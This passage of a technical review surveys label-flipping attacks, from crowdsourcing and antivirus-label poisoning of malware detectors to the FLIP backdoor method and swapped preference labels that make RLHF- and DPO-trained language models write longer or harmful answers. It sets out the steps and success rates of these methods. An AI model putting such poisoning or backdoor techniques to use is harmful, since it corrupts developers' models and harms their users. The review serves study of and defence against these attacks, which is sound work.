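| ZenCrowd | 20 (16) | 55 (28) | 10 (7) | 40 (1) |
| Dawid–Skene | 32 (22) | 27 (19) | 12 (9) | 71 (46) |

Chen and colleagues recommend the two probabilistic rules, ZenCrowd and Dawid–Skene, as substitutes. Average damage alone gives this recommendation little support, because majority voting did best on Temp and weighted majority voting did best on sentiment. But attacks computed on the probabilistic rules seldom fail. Attacks computed on the two voting rules had almost no effect on at least one victim in every data set, presumably because those rules don't give the malicious workers enough reason to look reliable. An attack computed on Dawid–Skene never had a success rate below 8.5 per cent. Avoiding failure matters more than a high average to an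 attacker who can't find out which rule the platform uses and may get only one attempt.

These success rates are much higher than in the first test, partly because of the budget. Every data set now had five malicious workers, each labelling half the items. On ER, Chen and colleagues put this at 2.76 per cent malicious workers, but each item has only three honest answers, so the five attackers supplied about 45 per cent of all the answers and could outvote the honest workers on any item they all chose. The increase on Temp is harder to explain. The number of malicious workers was the same as before and each labelled only slightly more items, yet the Dawid–Skene version's success rate rose from single figures to 22 per cent or more under every rule.

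SubPac's attacker also knows how the honest workers answered, which a crowd worker normally would not. Without this, the attacker cannot tell which items the honest workers disagree on. In a further test, the malicious workers saw the honest answers for only 30 per cent of the items and labelled only those. The platform used weighted majority voting, and the attack used Dawid–Skene as its substitute. SubPac's success rates were 1.84, 1.39, 0.16 and 0.30 per cent on the four data sets. The average is 5.7 times larger than that of the earlier attack, as Chen and colleagues stress, but on the sentiment data set the rate amounts to one or two labels in a thousand. Not knowing the merging rule reduced the attack's success much less than not knowing the other workers' answers.

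None of these experiments trains a classifier on the merged labels, so they do not show how much harm the overturned labels would do. The harm may be less than one would expect from the success rates, because the easiest labels to overturn belong to items that honest people disagree about, and many of these are probably borderline cases for a classifier too. In the experiments on SVMs, placing false labels close to the boundary did the least damage of the simple strategies. However, people and classifiers may find different items difficult.

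### Getting antivirus software to supply the false label

Outsiders can corrupt labels more directly in malware detection, because the labels come from software that anyone can test. VirusTotal, a public service, runs more than 70 antivirus engines on each file a user submits, and keeps the file and the verdicts. People who build training sets for learned detectors download both. They commonly label a file malicious if enough engines flag it, and benign if few or none do.

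In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) introduced AndroVenom, an attack that exploits this arrangement to target Android malware detectors. The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a small file that antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The app behaves as before, but an average of 20 engines flag it. The attacker puts the file where three widely used feature extraction methods ignore it, so the learned detector receives exactly the original app's features, but with the label "malicious".

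The detector cannot distinguish the result from a flipped label, but this attack differs from those in the earlier sections. The attacker changes a file so that somebody else assigns the label, and adds the file to the training data instead of relabelling an example already there. Lan and colleagues also distinguish it from both label flipping and clean-label poisoning, because the attacker never sets the label directly.

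AndroVenom was tested on about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. When contaminated apps made up 1 per cent of the training set, detection performance fell by as much as 15 per cent at the low false-alarm rates that a commercial product needs. In the integrity version of the attack, the attacker wants the detector to flag a particular harmless app as malicious, perhaps a competitor's. The attacker submits altered copies of that app whose features surround those of the original. Contaminating 0.015 per cent of the training data could be enough, which in some configurations meant five copies.

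AndroVenom's attacker needs to know something about the detector's features, but not its learning algorithm. If the features also covered the part of the app where the file is hidden, the contaminated apps would differ from ordinary ones, and the detector might learn to associate the label with that difference. The attack is also limited to changing labels from benign to malicious.

### Near-copies with the wrong label

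*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows malware detectors that removes both restrictions. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's algorithm, features or training data, but can submit files to antivirus engines and see the verdicts.

The attack works because antivirus engines and learned detectors classify files differently. Antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, which are short patterns from known malware, so a verdict may depend on a few bytes. A learned detector usually combines evidence from the whole file. A small change in the right place can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while leaving the features the detector extracts almost unchanged. The attacker can make malware look benign to the engines, which Yang and colleagues call evasion, or make harmless software look malicious, which they call defamation.

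On 13 commercial and free engines, changing fewer than one byte in 10,000 reversed an average of 91 per cent of malicious verdicts. Reversing benign verdicts was less reliable. No suitable change was found for three engines, and the success rate on the other ten averaged 86 per cent, with two engines at about 54 per cent.

A single mislabelled file is often too little to mislead a detector about a particular target, so the attacker submits many slight variations of it. The attacker also doesn't need a substitute model, because almost any accurate detector gives similar files similar scores. If the training set contains 100 near-copies of a file, all with the same false label, a detector that fits its training data will tend to give the original that label too. In the transfer experiments of the previous section, victims that memorised false labels showed little damage on other inputs. Memorisation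 is enough for this attack because the only input that matters is nearly identical to the mislabelled files.

Yang and colleagues simulated the whole process with 241,070 Windows files. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets, added contaminated files to the training set, and retrained eight detectors that use very different features, including summary statistics, raw bytes, instruction sequences, graphs of the program's structure and images made from the file. With 100 contaminated files per target, or 0.06 per cent of the training data, the detectors misclassified 92.08 per cent of the original targets on average, and every detector misclassified at least 87 per cent. Evasion succeeded for 97 per cent of the malicious targets and defamation for 88 per cent of the harmless ones. With five contaminated files per target, the detectors misclassified an average of 56 per cent of all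 targets.

The ratio of 0.06 per cent applies to each target separately. The experiment attacked all 60 targets at once with 6,000 contaminated files, which Yang and colleagues put at 3.7 per cent of the training data. They also attacked two targets individually, a copy of the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. In both cases, 100 files misled all eight detectors. That number can therefore be enough to attack a single target, although they tested only two this way.

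The contaminated detectors performed almost normally on everything else. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, fell by at most 0.15 points from 97.43, so a developer checking overall accuracy would not notice the attack. Yang and colleagues also tried six defences that filter suspicious training examples or combine several models, but 82 per cent of the attacks still succeeded against the most effective one. They suggest that developers limit the number or weight of near-identical files in the training set, a measure aimed at the 100 variations, but they did not test it.

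### The live test on VirusTotal

The simulation labelled a file malicious if any of the 13 engines flagged it, and benign otherwise. Under this rule, getting a harmless file labelled malicious is easier than getting a malicious file labelled benign, since a single false alarm is enough. Yang and colleagues therefore submitted altered versions of 30 harmless files and 30 malicious ones to VirusTotal itself.

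Before the change, no engine flagged the harmless files. Afterwards, an average of 25.9 engines did, well above the threshold of about ten that data-set builders commonly use to label a file malicious. Detections of the malicious files fell from an average of 52.4 to 29.4, which is also well above that threshold. Yang and colleagues therefore regard the defamation risk as confirmed and the evasion risk as only potential. They estimate that an attack covering all of VirusTotal's engines would leave more than 99 per cent of each file unchanged, but they acknowledge that this does not prove the attack would work.

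The live test confirmed only that a real service will attach malicious verdicts to harmless files. For the attack to succeed, a developer must then download those files and train on them, which the study assumes will happen. Developers who discard near-duplicates, rescan files after some months or accept files only from trusted sources might never use them.

The three attacks replace different parts of full knowledge with something the attacker can learn from the label source:

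| Attack | Label source | What the attacker relies on | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubPac | Crowd workers | The honest workers' answers | The platform's merging rule |
| AndroVenom | Antivirus engines | A gap in the detector's features | The detector's learning algorithm |
| Bi-Iocane | Antivirus engines | The engines' verdicts on test files | All knowledge of the detector |

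### False votes on spam

Mail providers have dealt with this kind of attack for years. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail uses clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to help determine each sender's reputation score. The clicks are also training data for rules that classify messages, so a false report is a false label. Genuine "not spam" reports are scarce because many users hardly ever open their spam folder, which may leave few honest reports to offset an organised group's false ones.

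The earliest case here is a lawsuit that Microsoft announced in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010). Microsoft alleged that Boris Mizhen and others had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Mizhen had settled an earlier suit over spam by agreeing to pay Microsoft $2 million, according to *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (Virus Bulletin, 2010). Neither article covers how much the alleged false reports changed what the filter let through.

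Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) give better evidence in *Spam or ham?* that the practice was widespread. They studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control other people's accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method picked out 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the votes cause the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, which lets spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. Spammers can gain this benefit without knowing how the filter learns.

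The same thing later happened at Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and that Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say that any of them shifted the filter. He advises other companies to make sure that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large share of the training data, and to compare each new classifier with the previous one before launching it.

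In all these cases, the attackers relied on volume. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone computed which messages to report, and spammers have little need to, because they want to change the labels on their own mail.

### The ransomware samples on VirusTotal

The best-known incident involving malware labels is less clear. It is listed as "VirusTotal Poisoning", a case from 2020, in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to make many variants of a single sample and had submitted them to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The variants' code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and all had the same compile time. Several antivirus vendors classified the variants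 as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run.

According to the entry, these files poisoned the data set that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The entry does not name a model, report any change in accuracy or cite a published investigation, and it lists the attacker as unknown. AVID (2023), another public database, repeats the description and credits the same McAfee team, so it is not independent confirmation.

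It isn't clear that the labels were wrong, because a developer might reasonably want a detector to flag a broken copy of a ransomware program even though it is harmless to run. The uploads could have been an attempt to corrupt training data, a test of antivirus products or something else. But the case shows that an outsider could put a large batch of near-copies into a shared source of training data and have several vendors label them, which is the step that Bi-Iocane requires.

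## Can changed labels alone plant a hidden behaviour in a deep network?

An attacker who only wants a network to confuse one class with another may not need a model at all. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings of road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4 per cent of the recordings and trucks 2.7 per cent. The attacker picked 48 training trucks at random and relabelled them as cars, which changed 0.5 per cent of the data. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the same as before the attack.

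This attacker has to know which recordings are trucks and be able to edit their labels, but needs nothing else on the full-knowledge list. The flips worked partly because the training set held only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips changed the labels of 26 per cent of them. (Dahme also lists a run with 192 flips, more than the number of trucks available.) Three in four trucks still had the right label, which would often be enough to keep a class recognisable. But cars outnumbered trucks by about 30 to 1, so for any recording that could be either, "car" was probably the better guess even before the attack.

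The unchanged accuracy is a little puzzling. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Either the clean network had recognised fewer, or the attacked network did better on other vehicles. Dahme reports that the clean network called almost no trucks cars, but not how many trucks it classified correctly. A network that called everything a car would score 84.4 per cent, so we can infer little from an overall score of 87.6 per cent about performance on the other five classes.

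### How much accuracy a rare class can cost

Suppose a class makes up a share β of the test data. Overall accuracy is then

βa + (1 − β)b

where a is the accuracy on that class and b is the accuracy on everything else. If an attack lowers a from a₀ to a₁ and leaves b alone, overall accuracy falls by β(a₀ − a₁). Both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the fall can never exceed β. For β = 3 per cent, an attack that takes the class from 96 per cent accuracy to zero costs 0.03 × 0.96, or about 2.9 points. Even a fall from perfect accuracy to zero costs only 3 points.

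This bound holds for any architecture, but only for attacks that leave the other classes alone. Dahme overstates it by writing that it holds for any attack method. A developer with a large test set might well notice a fall of 2.9 points. Dahme considers this smaller than the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation. A developer who checked the accuracy of each class separately would see the missing trucks immediately.

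The same kind of flip also affects networks that generate images. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) considers a network that produces an example of whatever class the user asks for. Many participants train it together, each on their own data, and a server combines their updates. If a share α of them relabel class s as class t with probability p, the amount of s that moves into t is

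Δ = α p r Π_s

where Π_s is the share of class s in the data and r is the influence of a malicious update relative to an honest one. For plain flipping, r = 1. If a fifth of the participants flip half their labels in a class that makes up a tenth of the data, about 1 per cent of all the data moves. Attackers can raise r by training on the flipped examples more often, and they need no data except their own.

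Larger classes are harder to attack this way without anyone noticing. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so β is 10 per cent. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) relabelled all 5,000 training trucks as deer. Overall accuracy fell from 92.4 to 83.0 per cent, nearly the largest fall the bound allows.

A backdoor avoids this problem because the network makes the chosen mistake only when the input carries the trigger. Dahme tried to plant one by stamping a small white square on the pictures of sound that the network takes as input. The network classified 94.87 per cent of trucks as cars with or without the square, because the false labels had already taught it to mistake trucks for cars in general.

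### How FLIP works

An attacker who controls only labels cannot put the trigger into any training image, as a conventional backdoor attack does. Jha and colleagues nevertheless found a way to choose false labels for ordinary images so that the network reacts to a trigger it has never seen. Their attack is called FLIP, for "flipping labels to inject poison", and it has three steps:

1. **Train reference models.** The attacker copies the data set, adds the trigger to pictures of trucks, labels those pictures "deer", and trains networks on the result. The attacker saves each network's parameters at regular intervals, along with the batches of images it trained on.
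2. **Fit soft labels to clean images.** A soft label divides an image between classes, for example 70 per cent deer and 30 per cent truck. Starting from saved parameters θ, the attacker computes one training update on a batch with triggers, which gives θ', and another on the same batch with the triggers removed and soft labels in place of the original ones, which gives φ'. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce ‖θ' − φ'‖² / ‖θ' − θ‖², and repeats this for many saved points.
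3. **Flip the highest-scoring labels.** An image's score is the value for its most favoured wrong class minus the value for its true class, measured on the logarithmic scale on which the network computes probabilities. The truck that is 70 per cent deer scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The attacker gives the images with the highest scores their favoured wrong labels, up to the budget.

If the two updates matched exactly at every point, training on the clean images with soft labels would produce the backdoored reference model. In practice they match only roughly, and rounding the soft labels to actual class labels adds error. But comparing single updates makes the computation manageable. Optimising directly for the attacker's true aim, a high success rate with high accuracy on clean images, is another bilevel problem and would mean working backwards through the victim's entire training.

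In the main experiment, the victim was a ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, and the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. Flipping 1,500 labels, or 3 per cent, made the network classify 99.8 per cent of trucks with the trigger as deer. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38 to 89.87 per cent. Jha and colleagues also relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, which shows how much the choice of labels matters. All figures are in per cent:

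| Labels flipped | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, random trucks | Clean accuracy, random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2 | 91.73 | 7.7 | 91.71 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 90.68 | 16.2 | 90.95 |
| 1,500 | 99.8 | 89.87 | 23.0 | 90.04 |

Clean accuracy is nearly the same in both cases, so the loss of accuracy comes mostly from the number of false labels, but the choice of which labels to change determines whether the backdoor works.

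FLIP does not require the flipped images to be trucks relabelled as deer, but most of them are. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam) counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 flipped images and 1,209 images with the new label "deer". FLIP therefore mislabels about 26 per cent of the trucks, almost the same share as in the traffic recordings, yet the network still recognises most ordinary trucks. Still, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on the attacked class fell by as much as 13.3 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.7. Each class is a tenth of the data, so the drop in that one class accounts for 1.3 of the 1.7 points.

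It is less clear why these particular images teach the network to react to the trigger. Resemblance to the trigger does not seem to explain this. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,500 trucks whose pixels most closely matched the wave pattern, the success rate was only 32 per cent. They also tracked the direction of the updates during training. At first the false labels pushed the network in almost the same direction as true labels would, but after about 200 batches the direction switched abruptly to that of the backdoored reference model. This describes what happens but does not explain which property of the images causes it.

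The method has limits even when the attacker knows the victim model. With a trigger that changes only three pixels, flipping 1,500 labels gave a success rate of 29.9 per cent. The wave pattern reached 57 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder data set.

### What FLIP's attacker needs to know

FLIP starts by assuming that the attacker has almost full knowledge. The attacker has the training images with their true labels, knows the victim's architecture and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), and chooses the trigger. Even in the main experiment, however, the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of its batches. To compensate, Jha and colleagues used 50 reference models with different starting points, but a single one worked nearly as well, with a success rate of 99.5 per cent.

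They then tested mismatches between the reference models and the victim, again with 1,500 flips on CIFAR-10 and the wave pattern:

| Reference models | Victim | Attack success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 63.0 |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32, different optimiser | 99.0 |
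| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32, different optimiser | 89.2 |
| ResNet-32 | Pre-trained vision transformer | 40.2 |

Knowing the victim's architecture did not always help the attacker. Against a ResNet-18, label flips computed on a ResNet-32 worked better than flips computed on a ResNet-18. Despite its name, the ResNet-32 is much smaller, with about 0.5 million parameters against 11.4 million, so this fits the earlier finding that simple models often make good substitutes. The attack lost more than half its strength against a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, with only its last layer trained. There is no result for flips computed on a matching transformer, so the loss could come from the mismatch or from a victim that is harder to backdoor.

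Xu and colleagues judged FLIP much less favourably. With 3 per cent of the labels flipped, the attack worked on a victim similar to the reference models but failed on other architectures, with a success rate of 3.4 per cent on a vision transformer. They call FLIP impractical for this reason. Part of the disagreement may come from the task. Their attacker wanted images from every class to trigger the error, while Jha and colleagues attacked only trucks in their mismatch tests. When Jha and colleagues did attack all classes, with a matching architecture, FLIP succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time, so the wider target alone does not defeat it. The combination of a wider target and an unfamiliar architecture may do so. Xu and colleagues were also comparing FLIP with their own attack, so an independent test would help.

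Seeing only part of the training data hurts the attacker more than guessing the wrong optimiser or the wrong one of the two ResNets. FLIP's success rate was 98.5 per cent with a random 80 per cent of the training images, 92.4 per cent with 60 per cent, 74.1 per cent with 40 per cent and 21.8 per cent with 20 per cent. That last rate is slightly below the 23 per cent achieved by mislabelling trucks at random, which needs no reference models. In the crowdsourcing scenario that motivated the attack, a single worker would rarely see even a fifth of a large data set, but a labelling company or a large group of workers acting together might see enough.

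In principle, FLIP requires much the same knowledge as the SVM attacks, except that the attacker needs to know the architecture and optimiser instead of the loss and the constant C. Unlike an availability attacker, FLIP's attacker must also be able to put the trigger into inputs after the victim deploys the network. Computing power is a small obstacle, since Jha and colleagues estimate that producing one reference model and one set of labels takes just under an hour on a single graphics processor.

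### The 2026 replication

Dey and Islam repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, they measured a success rate of 99.73 per cent over three runs and a clean accuracy of 89.47 per cent, close to the published 99.8 and 89.87. With the other main trigger, a small black-and-white patch, clean accuracy matched the published figure almost exactly, but the success rate was 32.4 per cent instead of 99.9.

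Dey and Islam attribute their low figure to using a different trigger. They put the patch in one corner of the image, while Jha and colleagues had put it in all four so that the trigger would survive random cropping, a routine training step that shifts each picture and cuts off its edges. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the original result was right. Dey and Islam ran the patch experiment only once and draw no conclusions from it about defences.

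Their successful replication is also narrower than it looks, because the false labels for trucks and deer were the ones that the original authors had released. It confirms that those labels backdoor a freshly trained network, but does not check the method for computing them. Better evidence for the method comes from three other pairs of classes, for which Dey and Islam computed new labels themselves. The attack succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time for dogs as cats, 94.4 per cent for cats as dogs and 99.4 per cent for cars as trucks. Dogs and cats are easy to confuse, and a network trained on clean labels already classified 6.1 per cent of dogs with the trigger as cats, but that accounts for little of the effect. (The study's main subject is label audits, some of which remove most of FLIP's effect.)

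### When the labels come from another network

Labels can also come from a neural network. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher", which may come from a stranger. The student trains on clean images, so researchers had thought that a backdoor in the teacher would not pass to it. Jha and colleagues confirmed this for a conventional backdoor. A teacher that reacted to the trigger 99.9 per cent of the time produced a student that did so 0.2 per cent of the time.

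They then gave the student FLIP's soft labels without the rounding in the third step. For a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with a clean accuracy of 92.97 per cent, beating ordinary FLIP on both measures. The attacker can blend in the true labels to make the change less obvious. With four parts true label to one part false, the success rate was still 86.1 per cent, and clean accuracy rose to 93.67 per cent, less than half a percentage point below a network trained on clean labels. A budget that counts flips would not describe this attack well, because the attack can alter every label slightly.

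### Triggers that are already in the data

FLIP's attacker fixes the trigger first and then looks for labels that will teach the network to respond to it. In several newer attacks, the attacker instead chooses a trigger that already appears in some of the training images and relabels those images. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the new label as it would learn any other association.

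Xu and colleagues find such a trigger automatically. They train an image generator with a hidden switch. Its training rewards it for producing realistic images, for making "on" images easy to tell from "off" ones, and for leaving the class of the image alone. On most data sets the switch ended up controlling colour. The attacker relabels the training images that look most like "on" images, and later uses the generator to switch on the same feature in any picture the victim should misclassify. They prove a lower bound on how often this works:

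success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is how often the trained victim fails to give the attacker's label to the kind of image the attacker relabelled, and ε measures how much the generator's pictures differ from those images. If δ is 5 per cent and ε is 3 per cent, the attack succeeds at least 92 per cent of the time. The victim's architecture affects this bound only through δ, so any network that learns the false labels well will be vulnerable if the generator is good enough.

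The experiments support this. Relabelling 1 per cent of the images outside the target class gave success rates above 90 per cent on four architectures, including a vision transformer, without a substitute for the victim model. On CIFAR-10, relabelling even 0.1 per cent, or about 45 images, gave 98.5 per cent. When the attacker saw only a tenth of the training data, the success rate was 90.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, compared with 20.4 and 1.3 per cent for FLIP. However, the attacker cannot choose the trigger and has to run each image through the generator, which in these experiments also needs the image's true class.

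An attack can work without a generator if its trigger is something people recognise. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) relabels the 1 per cent of images in which a concept such as water is most prominent, so that a picture of a duck on a lake is labelled as a boat. But the attacker also controls the training process, so the threat model is stronger than one in which the attacker can only change labels.

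*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to changing labels. The victims are object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attacker relabels that person as a stop sign or deletes the person's label. In a set of 118,287 photographs, 1,779 (1.5 per cent) contained the trigger. The researchers trained two detectors on the altered labels and filmed people with umbrellas in varying light, at different angles and from up to 17 metres away. The attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time, without anyone editing an image at any stage.

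This attacker can choose which labels to change from the label file alone, without a model, because a short program can find the people under umbrellas from the coordinates of the boxes. But the attack depends on how common the scene is, and it stopped working when fewer than 0.9 per cent of the images were affected. A natural trigger will also appear in the developer's own test images. If umbrellas are as common there as in training, about 75 of the 5,000 validation images would show the fault. That is too few to change an average much, but enough to notice when checking the images of people with umbrellas.

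## How exposed are the preference labels that train language models?

Chatbot developers use another kind of label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred. After a language model has learned from ordinary text and from examples of good answers, developers use these labels to train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker contaminates a label by marking the worse answer as the preferred one, leaving the prompt and the text of both answers unchanged.

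The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. It is a classifier of pairs. If one answer scores d points more than the other, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer it is σ(d), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer 2 points above a dangerous one. With the true label the loss is 0.13, and training widens the gap with a pull of σ(−2) = 0.12, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the gap. With the labels swapped the loss is 2.13, and training narrows the gap with a pull of σ(2) = 0.88. The swap reverses the direction of the update, and it also makes the update larger if the model already agreed with the true label.

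In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to a reference model, its version from before this stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. As Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, explain, the language model that best satisfies a given reward obeys

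r = β log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give the answer. Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The developer can put β log(π/π_ref) in place of r in the loss above and train the language model on the labels directly. A swapped label then makes the rejected answer more probable relative to the chosen one.

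### How swapped labels add up

The two pulls in the example, 0.12 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, differ by exactly 1, as they would for any gap. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this property in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* to plan attacks on a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores answers linearly. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. The shifts from separate flips add up, whereas in an SVM one flip can change the effect of another.

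The attacker starts from the parameters they want the victim to learn and calculates g, the gradient of the clean loss at that point. Training will stop there if the chosen label flips cancel g. Finding the smallest such set of flips is still NP-hard in general, but a lower limit is easy to calculate. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, or 50 when β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 10.

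Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 real preference pairs, using a target they had built by flipping seven labels. Both methods found those seven labels. Because the attacker had full knowledge and a solution existed by design, the test provides little evidence of how often an attacker could reach an arbitrary target. In a deep network, the shift caused by a flip also depends on the current parameters, and the effects of multiple flips no longer add up as simply.

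### Gradients against simple rankings

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a method of choosing which labels to flip that requires a lot of knowledge with a much simpler one. The attacker wants the reward model to score a particular target above or below the alternatives. The first method is a gradient-based attack that resembles PGA, but it also estimates how the trained parameters respond to each label, and it averages over several random starting points because the attacker doesn't know the victim's. The simpler method, called rank-by-distance, can raise the target's score by flipping the pairs whose rejected answer is most similar to the target. Training on the flipped labels raises the scores of those similar answers, and the target's score rises with them. The attacker can measure similarity on the raw inputs, which needs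 no model, or with a model's internal features or a reward model trained on the clean data.

Wu and colleagues attacked a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 30,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for harmlessness. The attacker's goal was to promote the answer that a reward model trained on clean labels scored lowest. Flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels, or about 90, gave a success rate of 100 per cent. Wu and colleagues then ran the whole RLHF process with a randomly chosen target answer. The language model picked that answer less than 1 per cent of the time before the attack, 93 per cent of the time after 1 per cent of the labels were flipped, and 99 per cent after 5 per cent were flipped.

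They ran the language-model experiment only once, and only with ranking attacks, because the gradient method required too much computation. They also explain that this data set is unusually easy to attack because it has relatively few distinct prompts and answers, so an attacker can flip the labels of many near-copies of a target. A more varied data set would contain fewer near-copies.

Their other victims were reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, and there they could compare the two approaches:

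- With the robots, the gradient attack did best, but ranking was about as good when the attacker could flip no more than 5 per cent of the labels.
- On Atari, the best versions of each hardly differed.
- On recommendations, ranking was clearly better against a neural network, reaching 100 per cent success with 5 per cent of the labels. Against a linear reward model the gradient attack was slightly ahead, and full success took 10 per cent.

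Knowing the victim's architecture made almost no difference in the robot experiments. On Atari, the best gradient attack was computed on a different network with simplified inputs. Success also fell fairly slowly when the attacker could see and change only part of the data. FLIP, by contrast, lost most of its effect when its attacker saw only a fifth of the training images. The preference attack may have held up better because an attacker can judge whether one pair resembles the target without seeing the others.

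### Making answers longer

The attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has a less obviously malicious goal. Called RankPoison, it makes a language model write longer answers, which costs more wherever users pay by the token (a word or part of a word), while leaving the model's safety training mostly intact. RankPoison uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get the closest scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping the labels does little damage to safety, and then flips those with the largest difference in length.

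The victim model was again LLaMA-7B with RLHF, and the attacker flipped 5 per cent of the labels. "Random" in the table means the attacker chose at random among pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

| Choice of flips | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's (per cent) | Harmful answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.1 | – | 7.4 |
| Random | 73.5 | 57.1 | 13.7 |
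| RankPoison, clean reward model | 85.6 | 73.1 | 9.9 |
| RankPoison, public moderation model | 90.8 | 75.7 | 8.3 |
| RankPoison, no quality check | 116.1 | 82.4 | 16.7 |

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the whole data set and has a clean copy of the reward model. The copy is unnecessary, because a publicly available moderation model worked at least as well in its place. (The low rate of harmful answers with the moderation model is not quite independent evidence, since the same model also graded the answers.) Answers grew even longer without any quality check, so the extra knowledge helped conceal the attack rather than strengthen it. Without the check, the attacker only has to compare answer lengths, which any annotator could do for the pairs on the screen. The study does not test an attacker who sees only those pairs.

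Kusaka and colleagues repeated the attack on DPO with three open models of up to 13 billion parameters. With 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the average answer grew longer by between 25 and 163 per cent, depending on the model and data set. They then looked for attacks that needed fewer flips. A reward model that uses a few thousand features cannot distinguish every possible labelling of 100,000 pairs, so many different sets of flips lead to nearly the same rewards, and the attacker can look for the smallest. This cut the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on a data set of 73,907 pairs and by 20 to 30 per cent on one of 160,800, but did not reduce it on one of 3,820. The attacks usually kept much of their effect, though in one case the increase in length fell by half. To find a smaller set of flips, the attacker must know the data and the model's initial features, but can get the features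 from the model if its weights are open.

### Making answers harmful

Undoing a model's safety training as a whole takes many more false labels than promoting one answer. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO on three open 7-billion-parameter models, using 42,537 pairs. When they only swapped labels, they had to change about 25 per cent of them even if they chose the pairs carefully, and 50 per cent for the same effect if they chose at random. They call such an attack impractical.

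An attacker who can also add a trigger to the prompts, which goes beyond label contamination, needs far fewer pairs. Attacks that chose pairs at random then needed 4 to 5 per cent of them, while attacks that chose carefully achieved a similar effect with 0.5 per cent, or about 212 pairs. To choose carefully, the attacker trains a model on clean data and picks the pairs in which that model most strongly favours the chosen answer. This is much like furthest-first flipping against an SVM.

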